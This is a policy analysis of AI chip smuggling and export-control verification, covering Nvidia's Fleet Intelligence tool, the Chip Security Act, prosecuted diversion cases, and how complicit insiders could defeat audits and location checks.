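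The estimated costs are low. Avellar and Grunewald, drawing on Brass and Aarne, estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. For comparison, the Indonesian company Indosat paid about $100 million for its 32 racks. The estimate leaves out the registry and the staff who would follow up missed replies, which may well cost more than the landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald note that the mechanisms only detect violations, and somebody still has to investigate them and enforce the rules.

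### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Nvidia announced its tool in December 2025 as software for managing large numbers of chips, not as a check on smuggling. It described the tool as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that monitors how customers use and configure their chips and what errors occur. Operators could track spikes in power use, monitor memory bandwidth and find hotspots. Nvidia said the part running on customers' servers would be open source, so customers could read the code and see what it sends.

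Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026. Nvidia's technical post describes a small software agent that runs on each server and streams measurements to a cloud service. The service keeps an inventory, raises alerts about the chips' health, and uses Nvidia's remote attestation service to check a chip against reference values for genuine hardware and software.

Nvidia's own descriptions of Fleet Intelligence contain little about location. The documentation's overview lists inventory, integrity and health. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that one of the tool's screens shows location information. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the country a chip was in could be estimated from the time its messages took to reach Nvidia's servers. Exame also reports that,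 according to the documentation, operators can group their equipment by physical location. Such a group may be only a label that the operator types in, which would be much weaker evidence than message timing.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence works with three generations of chips but provides cryptographic attestation only for the two newer ones, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That leaves out the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200 chips in the Houston and Los Angeles cases, in the largest part of the Tampa case by value, and in many of Megaspeed's servers. The limitation seems to come from the tool rather than the chips, since the H100 demonstration used the chip's attestation. For newer models, such as the B300 chips in the Keelung indictment, the tool could at least confirm which chip was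 responding.

In the procedure described above, the chip signs the random number while the landmark's clock is running, which ties the timing to the chip. Fleet Intelligence might instead time messages from the agent and request the chip's attestation separately. The timing would then show where the server running the agent is, and the attestation would show that a genuine chip exists somewhere, but a verifier would have to trust the operator that the chip is in that server. Nvidia has not said publicly which design it uses.

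### From an option to a condition of sale

Nvidia first made the tool compulsory for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cited Bloomberg in November 2026. Enrolment remained voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the tool.

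On 30 November, the day before Huang's first appearance before lawmakers, Nvidia went further and said it would require "neoclouds" (specialist AI chip rental companies) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the press release says customers can use the tool to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery, and that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. By comparison, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered about 52,000 H100 and H200 chips from a single server maker.

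TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia's announcement gave neither a starting date nor the method for checking location during audits, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no enforcement procedure or penalty. It is unclear how Nvidia will decide who counts as a neocloud. A pass-through company that presents itself as a telecoms firm or a university supplier may fall outside the requirement, and one that never switches its servers on cannot install the agent.

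In his opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang said that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Global Times, 2026). He added that no company could stop smuggling alone (TRT Haber). During questioning, he spoke of "sources of leakages" between Nvidia and its customers (Los Angeles Times, *‘I need to be more careful’*, 2026).

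The claim about purpose is more definite than anything Nvidia said when it introduced the tool. Nvidia then confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether this would help against smuggling, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The company may have had smuggling in mind from the start and preferred not to advertise it to customers. Nvidia has not announced a case in which the tool found a diverted chip. This is unsurprising because enrolment is voluntary, and someone planning to send servers to China would be very unlikely to enrol.

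### The Chip Security Act

Congress may make location checks mandatory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsored a House version. The Senate bill gave exporters 180 days to equip covered chips with location verification, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification for advanced chips.

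A looser August text from the House Rules Committee (2025) allows a year for compliance and requires location verification using technology that is "feasible and appropriate" as of the date the bill becomes law. The requirement applies before anyone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips already in a Malaysian data center would therefore be exempt until their owner re-exported or transferred them.

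The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The House version would also require licence holders to promptly report credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has reached the wrong user or shows signs of tampering, according to PolicyRisk. It would give the Commerce Secretary a year to study further safeguards, including the cost of defeating them at scale. The reporting duty might have mattered in June 2025, when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after incomplete inspections. PolicyRisk's summary does not make clear whether a customer's refusal to open a box would count as "credible information".

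The bill's sponsors then attached it to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Senate's version contained the bill by November, when The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed the chip bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval the bill needed to enter the final package, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the package's text, and both chambers still had to pass it. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a successful effort to remove a different chip bill at the same stage.

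Eastland describes the final version as directing the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". The "or" may let exporters comply without tracking location. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee accepted timed replies to a landmark, periodic audits at the buyer's site, or certifications by American companies that had kept secure control of their chips. Infobae likewise lists site inspections, sworn company statements and signals from the chip as acceptable. An exporter could then comply with the kind of audit that allegedly failed at Company-1's warehouse. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", but tracking is only one of the options.

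The flexibility is defensible because some legitimate buyers, such as defence contractors, run data centers with no outside connection, so a landmark could never reach their chips. A law that named one technique could also become outdated quickly. The Commerce Department could still make timed replies the normal method and allow audits only as an exception, so much will depend on the regulations.

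### Objections from the industry

Nvidia objects mainly on security grounds. In August 2025, when some policymakers were suggesting kill switches for exported chips, the company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). It argued that these would give hackers a way in. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* quotes a related statement, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products."

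This objection mostly doesn't apply to timed replies. The method needs a network path to the chip and a signature that the chip can already produce, and it gives nobody the power to switch the chip off. According to Infobae, the bill only calls for locating chips, so officials who discovered a diverted chip could not disable it. The tracking would not be secret either, since it would be a published condition of export. Still, any new firmware that answers outside messages adds code that an attacker can probe. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge this risk and propose giving the firmware only a limited interface with the rest of the chip.

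Nvidia's own solution avoids the firmware problem by leaving the check to software that the customer installs, so the customer controls the program that is supposed to show where its chips are. Firmware on the chip would be harder for a dishonest operator to alter, but it would also be closer to what Nvidia says it will not build.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, objected in March 2026 that the requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. The news article *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that the association has also argued that hasty legislation could undermine global trust in American chips. The claim that the method is untested is weaker now but still has some force. Researchers had shown the timing method on an H100 before the association wrote its letter, but a demonstration on one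 model doesn't show that the method would work on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners may be trying to cheat. GeoComply, a location-verification company that signed a letter supporting the bill and would probably gain business from a mandate, called better location checks a straightforward win for American security and industry.

According to Infobae, Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private that of course they could meet its requirements, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied his account. The company's announcement of 30 November is better evidence, because it would be strange to require customers to verify the location of their chips with a tool that could not do it.

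The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, concluded in September 2026 that signals from the chip were also the cheapest of the methods the bill would allow, according to the same report. Inspections require trained people, travel and the host government's consent, and BIS has struggled to complete the ones it already plans.

In October Nvidia also told MIT Technology Review that the diversion uncovered so far was tiny compared with the computing capacity China already had. That may be right, but the comparison includes only the cases that investigators or journalists have found, and location checks are one of the few ways to learn how many they have missed.

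Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require operators of advanced chips to hold a licence and each chip to verify that licence before connecting. A chip that failed the check presumably could not work, so Nvidia's warning about kill switches fits that proposal much better than the Chip Security Act.

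## What each kind of insider can falsify, and which checks still hold

A smuggler without inside help has to forge whatever evidence an inspector asks for, but insiders often produce that evidence as part of their jobs. The table compares the cases by who controlled the evidence and how the diversion was discovered. Apart from the guilty pleas, its entries are allegations or press reports as of early December 2026.

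| Case | Insider's role | Check defeated | Who controlled the evidence | How it surfaced | Scale | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro and Company-1 | Two senior salespeople, a "friendly" auditor | End-user review and company audit; a US inspection may also have failed | Sales staff and the buyer | Not public | At least $510m of servers | Sun pleaded guilty, Liaw denies the charges, Chang is a fugitive |
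| Hao Global, Houston | Reseller | Supplier's end-user questions | The reseller | Agents stopped a shipment, then received a tip | $160m planned, about $50m reached China | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan deny the charges |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | Distributor's owner | Suppliers' checks on the buyer | The distributor and a front company | Not public | 400 A100 chips exported | Four people charged |
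| Earthmade, Los Angeles | Reseller | End-user documents | The reseller | Not public | More than $300m | Lui charged |
| Aperia, Singapore | Cloud company's executives | End-user declarations | The buyer | Anonymous tip | About $390m in press reports | Wei and his companies contest the charges |
| Flying Tiger, Keelung | Staff of Nvidia, Super Micro, a distributor and a data center | Approved-buyer list and site visit | Staff who arranged the visit | Drug investigation and customs | 74 of 130 servers reached China | Nine people indicted, one of whom confessed |
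| Megaspeed | Data-center customer | Nvidia's inspections, left incomplete | Megaspeed | US monitoring for diversion | No diverted quantity established | No charges; blacklisted; denies wrongdoing |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | Server maker that found the tenant | None, since the chips stayed put | The operator and the server maker | Press report | 2,304 chips rented | No charges reported |

No public account describes a seller discovering a diversion through its own review of a customer. This is only weak evidence against such reviews, because an order that a compliance officer refuses never becomes a criminal case. Super Micro's compliance team may have helped expose Company-1 by holding its shipments, but prosecutors have not said what first drew their attention.

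How much gets through depends partly on when the scheme is discovered. In the Houston case, agents were already watching while Hsu was still buying. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that prosecutors estimate about $50 million worth of chips reached China. According to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), prosecutors say law enforcement stopped about $100 million more. The Commerce Department inspected Company-1 seven months after the $510 million worth of servers had allegedly gone.

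Sun may be able to say who arranged what at Company-1's warehouses. EconoTimes reports that his plea agreement, dated 12 November, requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. EconoTimes also gives Liaw's court date as 3 May 2027, later than the March trial expected in earlier reports.

### Attackers that published threat models leave out

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten checks on chip exports against three kinds of adversary: well-funded organisations linked to a state, companies that buy through shells, and firms set up to broker sales to barred users. All three are on the buyer's side, so the list does not include the seller's account manager or the auditor.

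Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections "high", meaning that any of these adversaries would find them difficult to evade. They cite the Super Micro indictment as a warning to inspectors, but the warning only helps if the inspector wants to find dummy hardware. They acknowledge that most of their mechanisms depend to some degree on trusting the exporter or the chip's owner, and that they based the ratings on their own judgement rather than tests.

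Technical papers tend to rank attackers by skill. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes the attackers are the most capable nation states, while Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, consider someone who has the chip and advanced laboratory tools. A salesman would rank near the bottom, but he can put a false buyer's name in the records that a location check relies on.

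### Sales staff at the server maker

Nvidia can link a chip's serial number to its key when it makes the chip. The server maker's sales staff supply the buyer's name later, and an outside smuggler cannot edit that name.

Suppose an account manager knows that 1,000 servers are going to Shenzhen. If he records them under the declared buyer in Malaysia, the servers will never reply to a landmark, and someone may ask why. The missing replies will seem normal if he instead records the servers under a customer whose servers nobody expects to reply, such as a defence contractor whose data center has no outside connection.

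The false entry only moves the gap to another customer's record. The seller's list now shows the contractor with 1,000 servers it never bought, so an auditor who compares that list with the contractor's own will find the mismatch unless the contractor lies too.

Sales staff can also falsify the record that a check took place. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, citing Digitimes, reports that an Nvidia sales manager in the Keelung case emailed headquarters that the site inspection was complete. Nvidia disputes that he knew of the diversion, but headquarters relied on his word whether or not he knew. The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* says this may be the first known case of legal action against an Nvidia employee over chip smuggling.

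### Auditors and the sample they draw

EconoTimes reports that Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that inspectors had been shown dummies. The indictment also says that one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. Dummies set up by an outsider enter the official count only if an auditor records them.

The 2,107 servers make a good example of what random sampling can do. Suppose 5 per cent of them, or 105, are missing, worth about $32 million at $300,000 each. An inspector draws 50 serial numbers at random from the factory's list, has those servers switched on and asks their chips to sign a random number. The chance that the draw misses all 105 gaps is

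(2002/2107) × (2001/2106) × … × (1953/2058) ≈ 0.075

so the inspector finds at least one gap about 92 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent are missing, or 21 servers, the same 50 checks succeed about 40 per cent of the time, and the inspector would need to check about 240 servers to get back to 92 per cent. If half are missing, five servers are enough to find a gap about 97 per cent of the time. Prosecutors say that the Super Micro defendants staged thousands of dummies, so switching on a handful of randomly chosen servers would very probably have exposed them.

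As with the boxes in the Megaspeed example, the 92 per cent means nothing if the insider picks the 50 servers.

An insider can also spoil a sample that someone else draws. If the inspector draws from the operator's inventory instead of the factory's list, any server the operator left off can't be selected. If the operator learns which serial numbers were drawn a week early, it has a week to prepare. An inspector who accepts a replacement for a server that is "in repair" may be letting the operator remove servers that would fail the inspection.

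Switching on the servers is harder in a warehouse, because each one draws far more power than an ordinary socket supplies. An operator that says it cannot run them there may be telling the truth. The sales contract could require it to move the chosen servers to a site with enough power while the inspector watches. The move would take a truck and a day or two of work, a small expense compared with the price of 50 servers.

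Inspectors also need to know whom they are talking to. In December 2025 Sun allegedly answered the Commerce officer's questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that companies submit their representatives' names and credentials in advance so inspectors can check them on arrival. But a complicit buyer will submit the impostor's name, so the inspector should confirm the name with the law firm.

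### Resellers and the end of the seller's records

A reseller can falsify records of what happens to chips after the server maker's own records end. Avellar and Grunewald describe a market with a few big distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, and many small resellers scattered around the world. They consider it impractical to follow every chip through that network, and they rate checks on export documents "low".

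A customer's own promises are weak evidence that it will comply. Covering Katy News reports that Hsu acknowledged in writing that the goods could not leave the United States without the required licence, and that he travelled to North Carolina to inspect the first order himself. A supplier could have taken both as signs of a careful customer. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) calls end-use certificates and letters of assurance "self-representations" and advises auditors to consider the incentives of whoever supplies their information. Hsu's acknowledgement was more useful afterwards, because it made it harder for him to claim he did not know the rule.

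A reseller that buys inside the United States may also avoid location checks, because the Chip Security Act would not cover a domestic sale like Lenovo's to Hsu. Nvidia would probably put the same firmware in every chip, so Hsu's chips might have been able to respond to a landmark server, but nobody would have been checking their location.

Congress could extend the duty to domestic sales above a certain size. American companies would then have to let a supplier check the location of equipment they own and might never export, and they would probably object.

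Resellers also have a legitimate reason for chips to be silent, since unsold stock is not running. This explanation becomes less plausible over time, because keeping hundreds of chips in boxes for a year loses the reseller money. A supplier could ask for the final customer's name when the stock sells and treat very old stock as a warning sign. If the reseller gives a false name, the chips will still be silent when that customer should be using them.

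### Operators and the staff who keep their records

When a chip does not reply, its operator can claim that it is being repaired, has been retired, or is in a room with no network connection. All of these happen in legitimate data centers, and an outside smuggler has no repair logs to support such claims.

The number of silent chips that an operator blames on repairs is a clue to whether chips have been diverted. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a US research center, which found that about 0.45 per cent needed physical replacement each year. At that rate, the 16,856 chips in 2,107 eight-chip servers would need about 76 replacements a year. An operator that blamed repairs for 5 per cent of them being silent, or about 840 chips, would be claiming eleven times the normal rate. Chips in a hot or badly run building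 may fail more often than those at a research center, but the operator would need to explain so large a difference.

A technician who keeps the deployment records could write 840 false repair tickets, but he could not create matching records at the manufacturer. If a chip went back under warranty, Nvidia or the server maker should have logged its arrival, so a repair that appears only in the tickets would stand out. This comparison is weaker for older chips because independent shops also repair them. If a chip is listed as retired, the verifier can ask to see it, since few companies scrap a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars in its second year. If a data center has no outside connection, the verifier has to visit because the chips there can't send a timed reply.

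Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests. BIS would pick chips by serial number, and the owner would have to ship them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. The posts would need secure storage and trained staff, and the owner would lose the use of the chips for a while unless BIS lent replacements.

The deadline is also less strict than it seems, because a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes only about four hours. Returning one chip on time is therefore weak evidence that it was in Malaysia, though returning 50 at once is much stronger. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a dishonest owner could send a replica or another chip carrying the right serial number. The embassy could detect either by testing the chip's key on arrival, if it had the equipment to run the chip.

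An operator might also gain control of a landmark. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes landmarks as servers in data centers around the world, so the staff of those data centers could have physical access to them. An operator that hosted the landmark for its own building could falsify the recorded times or lie about the landmark's location. Using several landmarks with different hosts would make this much harder. A secretly moved landmark would respond slowly to neighbouring landmarks, and false times recorded at one landmark would conflict with accurate times at the others.

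### What stays hard for insiders working together

A salesman, an auditor and an operator who cooperate can produce matching papers, a clean audit report and a warehouse full of dummy hardware. But they cannot make a chip in Shenzhen respond to an uncompromised landmark server in Singapore within 13 milliseconds, because light would need at least 17 for the round trip.

They cannot make a dummy server pass attestation either, since it has no key. They could hide a genuine chip behind the dummy and let it sign, but the signature would identify that chip. Someone checking the factory's list would see that the chip belonged to a different server.

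These limits apply only if an honest verifier sends the random numbers and receives the replies. A complicit auditor could leave 50 servers switched off and report that they had passed. The verifier should therefore be outside the building and get the signatures directly from the chips.

Extracting a chip's key would remove both limits, because a decoy could then sign as that chip. Tee and Happel write that Nvidia did not design its confidential-computing features to resist advanced physical attacks. They think tools such as focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes might be able to extract the keys, though they do not report extracting one from an Nvidia chip. A dishonest operator is well placed to try this because it can keep chips for months without anyone asking to see them.

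Each chip has its own key, so an attacker would have to repeat the work for every chip. That might be worthwhile for a government that wants a few hundred chips, but much less so for a broker moving 13,600. A software flaw that exposed the keys of every chip of a given model would be a much bigger problem.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a stronger defence, in which a tamper-proof enclosure would hold both the chip and a secure processor that handles the location check. The chip might destroy itself if someone tried to extract the key. The paper estimates that development would take one to two years, and mass production and retrofitting another year. Nvidia would probably object, since customers could reasonably fear that a fault would destroy an expensive chip.

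Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small manufacturing differences. Before a chip is sold, the manufacturer would run a program on it that makes parts of the chip race each other, and record the pattern of results as a fingerprint. A verifier would later have the chip run the program again with a chosen starting number, or seed. Tee and Happel ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on 24 H200 chips. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time.

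The program takes about 2.9 seconds, but ruling out China from Singapore depends on a margin of about 13 milliseconds, less than half a per cent of that time. Making the program run 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a round trip to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognise that an adversary might speed up the program or simulate the chip. They have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay the same over years of use and at different temperatures, or that the fingerprints can distinguish many more than 24 chips.

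Fingerprints could still help during an inspection visit, where exact timing matters less. An inspector could use one to confirm that a server contains the chip the factory registered, even if someone had copied the chip's key. The inspector would still have to trust whoever registered the fingerprints, since an insider who could change the list of fingerprints could change the chip's recorded identity.

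### Why rental passes every location check

Senator Tim Scott told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Chinese developers were reportedly making remote use of American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix's transcript. Those chips could all pass a location check, because their serial numbers, keys and reply times are genuine no matter who uses the chips.

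Avellar and Grunewald suggest "compute provisioning audits" for this problem. An auditor would use billing records and logs to calculate how much computing a cloud company supplied to each customer, then check the sum against the total hours billed. The 2,304 chips in the Indonesian deal can provide about 20.2 million chip-hours a year (2,304 × 8,760). If the bills account for 12 million hours, the operator has to explain the other 8 million. Electricity readings would help show whether the chips were idle during those hours.

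This check would expose computing that the operator left off its books, but it would not detect a false customer name on a bill. If Indosat billed INF Tech's work to a nominee company in Singapore, the hours would still add up. The operator's sales staff might be the only people who knew the real customer.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud, to catch customers that spread their work across several operators. Companies would find it awkward to share this information with competitors. The audits are also fairly intrusive, so Avellar and Grunewald would audit only customers above a certain size. A shell company that stayed below the limit at each operator would escape the audit unless the operators' shared records revealed a common owner.

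The November remote-access rule gives such audits a legal purpose they lacked when Avellar and Grunewald wrote. Because the rule's threshold is based on computing speed, an auditor checking compliance would also need to know how many chips each customer could use at once.

### Dividing custody of the evidence

One remedy is for Nvidia to register every chip's key before the chip reaches a server maker, and for someone outside the company to hold the list. BIS could hold it as part of the central registry that Avellar and Grunewald propose. BIS's existing export filings record shipments, not what a site currently holds. But there is a precedent for collecting more, since BIS already requires preapproved data centers to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

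A registry would stop a salesman from altering the link between a serial number and a key. He could still enter a false buyer, so the registry would need the buyer to confirm each entry, but a pass-through company would willingly do so. Covering resales abroad would also require cooperation from foreign governments and re-exporters, which Avellar and Grunewald think may not be feasible everywhere.

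If Nvidia controlled the landmarks, the server maker's staff could not tamper with them, and neither could the operators hosting them, provided Nvidia secured the machines. But Nvidia would still have a conflict of interest, and Taiwanese prosecutors accuse one of its managers of helping a diverter. BIS or another company could run a second set of landmarks for at most about $12.5 million a year, according to the published estimate. Neither set could check chips that have not yet been installed.

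Someone also has to act when a chip stops reporting its location. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that defends the Chip Security Act, stresses that companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This protects customers' privacy, but it lets the seller decide what counts as credible. At Super Micro, that decision could have fallen to compliance staff whom Liaw and Chang allegedly pressured to release shipments.

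Automatic reporting would take the decision to report away from the seller, so a salesman could not talk a compliance officer out of alerting BIS. For example, BIS could receive an alert whenever more than 5 per cent of a customer's chips missed the deadline for a first reply. Many alerts would be false, and BIS would need staff to sort them. A customer with a good excuse could also gain several months.

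*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, by Grunewald, proposes inspections by independent firms that BIS would accredit and could penalise. BIS itself has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips, with more visits to bigger sites, would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a randomly chosen chip's diversion within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 per cent of the price of the chips. That is roughly $3,000 a visit, which seems low for a trip abroad, but even ten times as much would be a small share of the chips' price.

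Company-1 had a company audit and a federal inspection within four months, so infrequent checks were not the problem. Grunewald's estimate assumes that an auditor who visits will notice the diversion, but under his proposal the importer would hire the auditor, so Company-1 could have looked for another friendly one. The threat of losing its accreditation would discourage an audit firm from cheating, and so would having BIS assign the auditor and collect the fee. BIS would then need a few more people than the 6 to 14 that Grunewald thinks it would take to run the programme.

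Hiring an outside firm does not guarantee a better audit. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) compared four ways of sourcing auditors at a global apparel brand that monitored working conditions at its suppliers. The brand's own auditors recorded more violations. They may have been more thorough because the brand wanted to know about problems, or they may have known better what to look for. At Super Micro, employees who wanted the sale to go through allegedly influenced the audit, so in-house auditors would have needed protection from the sales department.

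Unannounced visits would give an operator less time to set up dummies, but they require a right of entry in the sales contract. BIS also needs the host government's consent, and getting it may take long enough for the operator to learn of the visit. Operators could fairly object that a surprise visitor might disturb other tenants. Video inspections are cheaper and can start at short notice, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator could replace the footage with AI-generated video. They suggest asking staff on camera to do unpredictable things, such as opening a particular rack.

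Visits are also limited because inspectors go to declared sites. Avellar and Grunewald note that nuclear inspectors relied heavily on visiting declared sites before 1991, which contributed to their failure to find Iraq's secret weapons programme. Chips diverted to Shenzhen will not be at any address an operator declares. A visit can show that they are missing, but finding them takes customs records or someone who knows where they went.

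Informants can supply such knowledge, and tips helped expose the diversion in Singapore and New Jersey. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) proposes rewards modelled on those of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases. The size of the reward matters because insiders can also profit from diversion, and one Super Micro manager allegedly asked for a share of the Keelung scheme. Tom's Hardware reports that the scheme made $21.2 million in profit on 74 servers, about $287,000 per server. Ten per cent of a penalty equal to that profit would be $2.1 million, while the two Super Micro managers each received a bonus worth less than $100,000.

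Rewards for informants would come out of penalties, so they need not cost taxpayers much, but officials would have to investigate false tips from rivals and dismissed employees. The US government may also struggle to collect a penalty from a small trading company in Taipei, and an informant there would get nothing if it couldn't collect. He might lose his job, and American protection against retaliation may not cover him.
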